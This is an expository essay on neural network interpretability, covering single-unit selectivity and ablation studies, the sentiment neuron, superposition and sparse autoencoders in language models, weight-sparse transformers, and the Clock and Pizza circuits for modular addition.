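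Gale and colleagues then examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three other classifiers, and none passed the 75 per cent standard. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Network Dissection checks whether a unit is active where a bus appears in the image, while Gale and colleagues relied on one label for the whole photograph. If a unit responded to a bus in the background of a picture labelled as something else, they would count the response as a false alarm.

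### Removing selective units

Finding out what a unit contributes to a network requires an intervention. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, silenced units one at a time by fixing their activation at zero, and measured how much the network's error rose on new images. They then checked whether units that were more selective, by the measure based on averages, caused more damage when silenced. A rank correlation of 1 between selectivity and damage would mean that more selective units always caused more damage, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they tended to cause neither more nor less.

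In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from silencing it was 0.095, and silencing many highly selective units had almost no effect. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. In a 50-layer network with 1,000 classes, silencing selective units was no more harmful than silencing others. Morcos and colleagues conclude that methods focused on highly selective units may be misleading.

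This is good evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, but it doesn't fully test the unit's functional role. If a network with 1,000 equally common classes lost its cat unit and then failed on half the cats it had recognized, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points, so the relevant measure is accuracy on cats. The same failure would be much easier to see with ten classes, so this objection applies less to the results from the two smaller tasks.

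In 2018, researchers from the Network Dissection group measured how removing units affected individual classes. According to Gale and colleagues, removing the most selective units tended to harm performance on the matching class more than on others. Freiesleben puts the average drop for the matching class at around 8 per cent, with one extreme case of 50 per cent, and considers this too small to show that the units represent the concepts. He expects that even removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would do little harm.

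That prediction may be wrong, because the 37 units may carry similar information. If they do, removing one leaves 36 others that still carry it, and removing all of them could do far more damage than the single removals suggest. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite redundancy as a reason why removing single units can be misleading, and note that a study removing several at once found selectivity beneficial. Freiesleben's definition also lets a combination of units count as a part, so the group might meet his conditions even if none of its members does.

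Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing a unit from a trained network can show whether the network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to develop them. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes their finding that networks don't need to learn selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity is important for learning early in training, so selective units might help a network learn even if it doesn't depend on them afterwards.

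These results concern selectivity for whole classes, such as cats. Morcos and colleagues didn't test selectivity for simpler features and say their results may not apply to it. In another 2018 study, which Leavitt and Morcos cite, removing units that responded to lines at a particular angle harmed classification more than removing less selective units. Single units might therefore play clearer roles for simple features such as lines than for whole classes.

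### The sentiment neuron

The strongest early candidate for a concept represented by a single unit came from text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character), without labels marking reviews as positive or negative. When they ran the network on film reviews, they found one unit whose final activation was usually at one level for positive reviews and another for negative ones.

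A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units and 94.09 per cent for the best system at the time. The unit therefore meets the coactivation condition far better than the butterfly unit does.

Radford and colleagues infer from the gap of 0.58 points that the unit holds almost all the information the network retains about sentiment. But the gap would also be small if other units held copies of the same information. To find out whether they do, someone has to remove the unit and test how well the remaining units predict sentiment.

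In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest studied what happens when the sentiment neuron is removed. Freiesleben cites their work as evidence that removing neurons that seem to have a clear meaning has little or no effect on performance. He gives no figures and doesn't say how they measured performance. The measure matters because a network could go on predicting characters well while losing some of its ability to separate good reviews from bad ones.

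However, changing the unit's value clearly affects the reviews the network generates. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1, the network generated positive reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, the reviews were mostly negative. Some of the negative reviews included positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

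Freiesleben's functional role test involves "removing or manipulating" a unit, and the sentiment neuron seems to pass on manipulation but fail on removal. Both results can hold, because the rest of the network may respond to the unit when it has a strong value and still get the same information elsewhere when it is missing. The unit would then have a real causal role without being the only place where the network represents sentiment.

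Experiments on image generators support the same conclusion. López-Rubio's *Throwing light on black boxes* describes networks in which researchers could add an object to a picture by turning on one or more units associated with it. The network also adjusted the surroundings, for example by adding reflections when a window appeared. Turning a unit off could make an object vanish. López-Rubio argues that categories such as chairs and trees are therefore present in the images themselves and don't come from the people who trained the network. But because people chose which categories to look for, the experiments show only that some human categories are among the patterns that networks learn. Freiesleben also considers generators more promising than classifiers, arguing that making an image requires more concepts than sorting one.

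### Räz on the limits of concept detection

Räz (2023) views these methods more favourably in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. He treats having a concept as an ability that doesn't require a mind, and he distinguishes the set of things a concept applies to from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. Researchers had reported that one scene classifier learned to detect airplanes and used this to recognize both airfields and hangars. Räz takes such findings as evidence that networks learn useful relations between concepts and not just lists of examples.

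Räz also thinks current methods are unreliable at identifying which concept a network has learned. Network Dissection can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so the best match may be wrong. Any set of examples also fits more than one concept, so where people see an airplane, a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz proposes applying several independent methods to the same network and trusting a concept more if they agree. He also suggests testing the methods on artificial images in which the intermediate concepts, such as body parts, are already labeled.

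Freiesleben objects that the evidence from Network Dissection and from generated images concerns coactivation. If both methods label a unit "airplane", their agreement is better evidence of what activates the unit, but doesn't show what the unit contributes to the prediction. It also wouldn't rule out the label "shiny tube", because airplanes and shiny tubes activate the unit in the same pictures.

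Freiesleben and Räz disagree less about single units than Freiesleben suggests. He presents Räz as convinced by the evidence for concepts in individual units, but Räz writes that networks don't represent concepts only in individual neurons, and that some concepts seem to be spread over several layers.

Both discuss testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which looks for a concept in a combination of units rather than a single one. It starts with pictures that contain a concept, such as the colour red, and pictures that don't. A simple classifier finds the weighted combination of a layer's units that best separates the two sets. The weights define a direction, and researchers move the layer's activations slightly along it to see whether the prediction changes. Freiesleben reports that such tests showed that image classifiers relied on red to recognize fire engines, and he counts this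 as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. TCAV comes closer than Network Dissection to testing functional role, but the part it tests is a direction that can involve every unit in the layer.

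## Features stored as overlapping directions in language models

Researchers who study language models have developed the idea behind TCAV, that a direction can represent a concept, into a general proposal about what a network's parts are. The activations of a layer with 512 units are 512 numbers, which together specify a point in a 512-dimensional space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a network's representation linear if each feature of the input corresponds to a direction in that space. In a linear representation, when several features are present, the layer's activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

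If this is right, each direction has a fixed meaning even though single units don't. Someone who knew the directions could read them one at a time, like the units of a localist code.

A layer with 512 units can have only 512 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably needs to represent far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks store the extra features in overlapping directions, which they call superposition. Superposition would explain polysemantic units, because each unit would contribute to the directions of many unrelated features.

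### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features, A, B and C. Their directions can point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the products. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets negative sums to zero.

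| Features present | Readings for A, B, C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the overlap gives B and C readings of −0.5, which the rectifier sets to zero. When A and B are both present, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the next layer receives the same readings as when none of them is present.

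Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. The alternative is to give A and B a unit each and drop C. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error is 1.5p²(1 + p) when the three features have overlapping directions and p when C is dropped.

| How often each feature is present | Error with three directions | Error with C dropped |
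|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| 1 input in 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Many features of language are rare in this sense. Most words in a text, for example, don't refer to Martin Luther King.

### Superposition in trained toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such arrangements. Their networks squeezed a list of made-up features, x, into a smaller number of dimensions and then tried to recover it:

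x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, and b is a list of constants. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared error, which counted some features more heavily than others.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by about 0.31, but a negative constant in b can push the small readings this causes below zero, and the rectifier then sets them to zero. Networks without the rectifier never stored more features than they had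 dimensions.

Larger layers have room for many more features because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as one with far more features than units, but far fewer active features than units.

These experiments show that superposition can arise in training. They don't show that a language model has a definite list of features, because the researchers chose the features in the experiments themselves. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalizes to real networks. They also have trouble defining a feature. They prefer to define it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit to, but they admit that this is slightly circular.

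### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

In a real language model, researchers have only the activations and must work back to the directions. A common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, f. The decoder tries to rebuild x as a sum of directions, one for each number in f. The directions form a dictionary, and each direction, together with its number in f, is an entry in it. Training minimizes

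loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the entries. The setting λ controls the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and low total activity. With more entries than dimensions, the same activations can be rebuilt in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favours those that use few entries. Designers usually fix the length of each direction, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions.

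The loss has no term for meaning or for the language model's output. After training, a person or another language model reads the text that activates an entry and labels the entry.

### Results on language models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They studied a layer with 512 units, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. From 8 billion recorded activations, their main SAE learned 4,096 entries, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew, neither of which corresponded to any unit. One of the researchers then rated the interpretability of samples from entries and units without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for entries and 0 for units, where scores above 8 meant quite interpretable.

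Bricken and colleagues also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This worsened the language model's predictions 21 per cent as much as setting the whole layer to zero did, so the SAE recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. An SAE with 131,072 entries recovered 94.5 per cent. They warn that such figures can mislead, because the remainder may depend on many rare features.

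When they then turned off the DNA entry, the model got worse at predicting DNA sequences, and when they fixed an entry at a high value, the model wrote text that fitted the entry's label. Such entries come close to meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions, coactivation and functional role, which few single units in image classifiers did.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures, although the SAEs had been trained only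 on text. Changing entries changed the model's output in ways that matched the entries' labels.

About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million active entries. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to test whether it reflects the model's computations.

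### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs find a network's basic parts, SAEs of different sizes should eventually find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 dictionary entries, all trained on one layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its parts don't break down into simpler ones).

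The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Leask and colleagues compared entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every entry in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions.

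A bigger dictionary may not solve this, because its entries may not be atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six entries and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, using both adds 2 to the penalty. A single "blue square" entry gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the combination, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

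To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke each direction down into about four simpler parts. The entry for Albert Einstein, for instance, had parts for scientists, famous people, German, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

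However, the simpler parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. "Famous German scientist" describes people other than Einstein, and the unexplained part could contain whatever distinguishes him from them. So the network may still use Einstein as a unit of its own. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that the entries an SAE learns depend partly on its size and its penalty. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

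### Dictionaries from different training runs

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ if their training starts from different random weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, an entry from one run had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most entries reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

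Together, the unstable entries covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, so they were not just noise, but each SAE divided the region differently. Similarly, one map of a room could measure distances north and east while another used north-east and north-west, and both would describe the same floor.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found much less agreement between runs. At the same threshold of 0.7, it could uniquely match only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of entries, on models that included Gemma 3 and Llama. It attributes this to large dictionaries, which allow many equivalent solutions. But the GPT-2 dictionaries were even larger relative to the model, so size alone can't explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that one-to-one matching barely changed their result, so the matching rule probably doesn't explain the gap either. By contrast, *Circuits, Features,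 and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared two sizes of dictionary for the early layers of a chemistry model and found that over 80 per cent of the smaller dictionary's entries had counterparts in the larger one with a similarity above 0.9. How stable the entries are seems to depend heavily on the model and the layer.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that agreement between training runs is a prerequisite for finding a network's true features, since two different dictionaries can't both match those features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a training method that improves agreement on both vision and language models. But agreement isn't sufficient, because a method could produce the same wrong dictionary every time.

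### Good scores without the right features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from known features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE. When all features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The best recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

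Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. These partly random SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests.

| Test | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, with automatic scoring | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
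| Editing the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is strong evidence that passing the tests doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's features, but weaker evidence that the entries of ordinary SAEs are meaningless. In one of the partly random designs, each direction only had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A direction of length 1 can meet that condition and still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the starting point, so training could still add real information.

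### Simple features take up more of the activations

SAEs may also miss features that matter to a network but explain little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two properties of its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). The network computed both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. Most units responded to the easy property, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually responded more to the easy one.

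The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first. It narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard property first. Networks can also encode a hard property in several different ways, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

Lampinen and colleagues discuss other methods of analysis, but the same bias could affect SAEs because their reconstruction error also depends on variance. An SAE that missed the hard property completely could still explain up to 95 per cent of the variance in this layer, which is above the minimum of 65 per cent that Templeton and colleagues report for their SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet.

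Interventions only partly solve this problem, because researchers can intervene only on features they have already found. If they make one feature very strong, it may also hide the effects of others and look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of that behaviour the known features don't explain.

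They also use homomorphic encryption to show that a network can, in principle, compute without readable directions. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can work through a problem step by step even though none of its intermediate states has a readable meaning. The method is too slow for many practical uses, so trained networks are unlikely to work this way.

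### From a list of features to an explanation

Even a complete, correctly labeled dictionary of a network's features wouldn't explain how the network produces its output. Suppose two networks classify reviews, and each has one feature for "good" and another for "not". The first classifies a review as positive if "good" is present and "not" is absent, while the second does so whenever "good" is present. The two networks have the same features, but only the second classifies "not good" as positive.

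A compositional explanation of a language model would also have to show which earlier features activate a given feature and how that feature affects later ones. In the interactive activation model of reading, researchers could read this directly from the weights. Bricken and colleagues call the decomposition into features "just the beginning" of the work.

Labels are a further difficulty because they usually describe what activates an entry, not what it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores the two separately. When researchers changed entries with a high input score and a low output score, the text did not visibly change. Templeton and colleagues caution that a model with a feature for lying may represent the concept of lying without telling any lies.

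Researchers disagree about how well SAEs work for steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations. *AxBench* (2025) tested methods on 500 concepts and reported that simple baselines outperformed SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reported that SAEs can outperform such baselines. But successful steering shows only that a direction influences the output, possibly through later layers that nobody understands.

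### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network whose own parts are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues tried this by limiting how many units could be active at once, but abandoned the approach. They explain why using an example with a single unit that is either on or off and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the unit is on for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic unit even though the features never occur together.

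In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. They trained language models with most weights forced to be zero, so each unit can interact directly with only a few others. For several simple tasks, they reduced the model to the smallest part that could still do the task, called a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit from the full network, performance on the task fell severely. This rules out the redundancy that makes single-unit removals in image classifiers hard to interpret.

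*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further, reporting that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models. If this holds up, people could interpret these networks' connections as well as their units, as they could with the interactive activation model, but training would have produced both.

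The evidence so far concerns simple tasks, and the sparsity restriction limits what the models can learn. A readable circuit in a sparse network doesn't show how an ordinary network does the same task. The OpenAI researchers have started to address this by training a sparse model together with an existing ordinary one, using linear maps, or "bridges", that convert each model's activations into the other's. The two models can then exchange layers and still predict text well. But the sparse circuit would explain the ordinary model only if the bridges preserved the steps of the computation as well as its results.

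## A small network for modular addition, explained part by part

Philosophers and psychologists disputed whether a distributed code can have meaningful parts long before anyone trained sparse transformers. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't account for the way people combine ideas. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that people build both thoughts from the same parts, arranged differently. In a network without such parts, understanding each sentence would be a separate ability, and training could easily produce one without the other.

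*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument as a dilemma. Either a network lacks systematicity, or it is systematic only because it carries out a classical program of symbols and rules, in which case it adds nothing to the theory of the mind. The paper also reports two objections. David Chalmers pointed out that the argument relies on basic features of all networks, including those that carry out classical programs, so it would prove that those programs lack systematicity too. Robert Hadley noted that someone could write a classical program that isn't systematic, so symbols and rules don't guarantee systematicity either.

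### Recovering the parts of a sentence

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered more directly by building a distributed code that has constituents. In his 1990 tensor product representations, one list of numbers stands for a thing and another for its role. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a code for that thing in that role. Adding several of these codes together gives the code for the whole.

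Suppose John is (2, 1) and Mary is (1, 3), while the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Four units hold the products. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out.)

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary as loved one | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| **"John loves Mary"** | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Mary as lover | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
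| John as loved one | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| **"Mary loves John"** | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

Every unit is active in every row, so no unit stands for John, for Mary or for either role. But anyone who knows the codes for the roles can work out who loves whom. In "John loves Mary", half the sum of units 1 and 2 is 2, and half the sum of units 3 and 4 is 1. These two numbers are John's code, so John is the lover. Subtracting instead of adding gives the loved one: (3 − 1)/2 is 1 and (4 + 2)/2 is 3, which is Mary's code. The same steps recover both people from "Mary loves John".

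The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. A third role would interfere with them, as overlapping features do in superposition, unless the designer added more units.

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that John's code isn't really in such a network. Only the four activations exist and have effects, and John's code appears only when someone does the arithmetic. This is a fair objection to the code by itself, but a later layer can do the same arithmetic with fixed weights, and then the output does depend on who the lover is. We therefore have to experiment on a particular network to find out whether a recoverable part has any effect. Smolensky's codes are also designed rather than learned, so they don't show that training would produce anything similar.

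The philosopher Ryan Nefdt asks which parts of a trained network could bear meaning. Semantic composition needs such parts, and researchers must identify them before they can say that a network composes meanings. Good test results aren't enough to show this, because a network can produce outputs with compositional structure without combining meaningful parts.

Russin and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a language has ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and how to combine them, while another might have memorized what each of the 100 sentences means. They would agree about every sentence until someone introduced a new name. Nefdt thought the parts of trained networks were too hidden to tell which speaker a network resembles. He suggested removing components and comparing networks trained on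 the same task, and researchers have since done both with networks that learn to add.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Their main network has one layer of attention, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by 512 hidden units. It receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score.

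Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by combining rotations. It starts by turning each number into a point on a circle, which it records as a cosine and a sine: cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and the same for b. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the 113 numbers wrap around the circle. The attention and the hidden units then combine the two points according to the identities for adding angles:

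cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores each answer, c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This last step needs only fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the inputs. The score is highest when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer.

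With 7 in place of 113, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4, the network would place 5 at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and a sine of about 0.97. Those are the coordinates of 2, the right answer, since 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

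| Answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The table also shows why a network would use several frequencies. The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the nearest wrong answers with one frequency, and 1.60 higher with two. Modulo 113, two wrong answers would always score 0.998 with a single frequency, so a little noise could change the result. The network uses five frequencies, whose waves add up at the right answer and mostly cancel at the others.

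### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues split the input weights into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had more than negligible strength, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, were enough to rebuild the weights that connect the hidden units to the answers, with an error less than 0.55 per cent as large as the original weights.

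These patterns would be unlikely if the network used another method, but they don't show what the hidden units compute. The researchers therefore measured the activations along each of the ten directions for every pair of inputs. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), close to the equal and opposite coefficients that the identity requires. Across the ten directions, the predicted cosine or sine of the sum explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance.

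They then changed the network and measured its prediction loss. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
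| Remove the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

The improvements matter little, because the loss was already tiny. The more important result is in the last row, where removing the ten directions made the network worse than chance, so the hidden layer holds no spare copy of the answer. The possibility of a spare copy made it hard to interpret the removal of single units from image classifiers and of the sentiment neuron. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also did significant damage, while removing any other frequency did none.

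This is a compositional explanation, like the account of how the heart pumps blood. It is still approximate, since 79 of the 512 units didn't fit the formulas well enough to replace.

The code is distributed over numbers, because every number affects many units and every unit responds to many numbers. But most units belong to one frequency, with 44 of them in the group for frequency 14, so the code is fairly close to localist relative to frequencies. This supports Plaut and McClelland's point that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a particular set of things. The grouping also made this network easier to analyze part by part than one in which every unit was used for every frequency.

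### From memorized sums to a rule

The network went through both conditions that Evans imagined. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right while failing on the rest, like the speaker who has memorized sentences. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this late and sudden improvement grokking.

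To see what changed during training, Nanda and colleagues repeatedly removed the five frequencies from the scores and tested the network on its training pairs. A network that had memorized the pairs shouldn't need those frequencies, and for the first 1,400 passes this one didn't. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it depended on them more and more, although it still did badly on new pairs. Its performance on new pairs improved only after that, as training removed what remained of the memorized answers.

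*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to show that interpretability can explain how networks learn as well as how they process information. With this explanation, researchers could see a rule forming before any test of the network's answers could have revealed it. But the method required knowing which frequencies the finished network would use, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the improvement would come.

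The finished network is systematic in a small way, since it gets 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 right for the same reason. But it doesn't preserve the two numbers as constituents of the sum. Once it has computed the cosine and sine of the sum, it represents 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 identically, whereas a tensor product would keep both numbers recoverable. Losing the numbers doesn't matter for addition, but a similar loss would matter for a sentence like "John loves Mary", where the listener has to know who loves whom. So the case shows that people can explain a trained, distributed network by its parts, but not that such networks combine meanings in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn thought human thought requires.

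### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a standard transformer and one whose attention they held constant to add modulo 59. The standard transformer used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other also placed numbers on circles but used a different method, the Pizza.

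The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, and attention makes this possible. The Pizza averages the two points instead, which gives the point halfway between them. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. It does this with absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU units, and the resulting score is

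score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. If they are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet, and every score is close to zero. In the example with modulus 7, four kinds of pair have the answer 2:

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
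|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

This difference lets researchers tell the two methods apart. When Zhong and colleagues cut the constant-attention network down to one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only its best circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

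Weaker evidence could have been misleading here. Someone who tested only the Clock formula on this network would have found a fairly good fit, at 75 per cent, and inputs arranged in neat circles, and might have tested no further.

Many networks fitted neither description. Zhong and colleagues found circular inputs, by their strict criterion, in only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks they trained and in 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and they left most of the analysis of these for later. This variety shows that a network's success at a simple task reveals little about its method. Most of the networks had weakened attention, so the percentages don't measure how common the Clock is in ordinary transformers.

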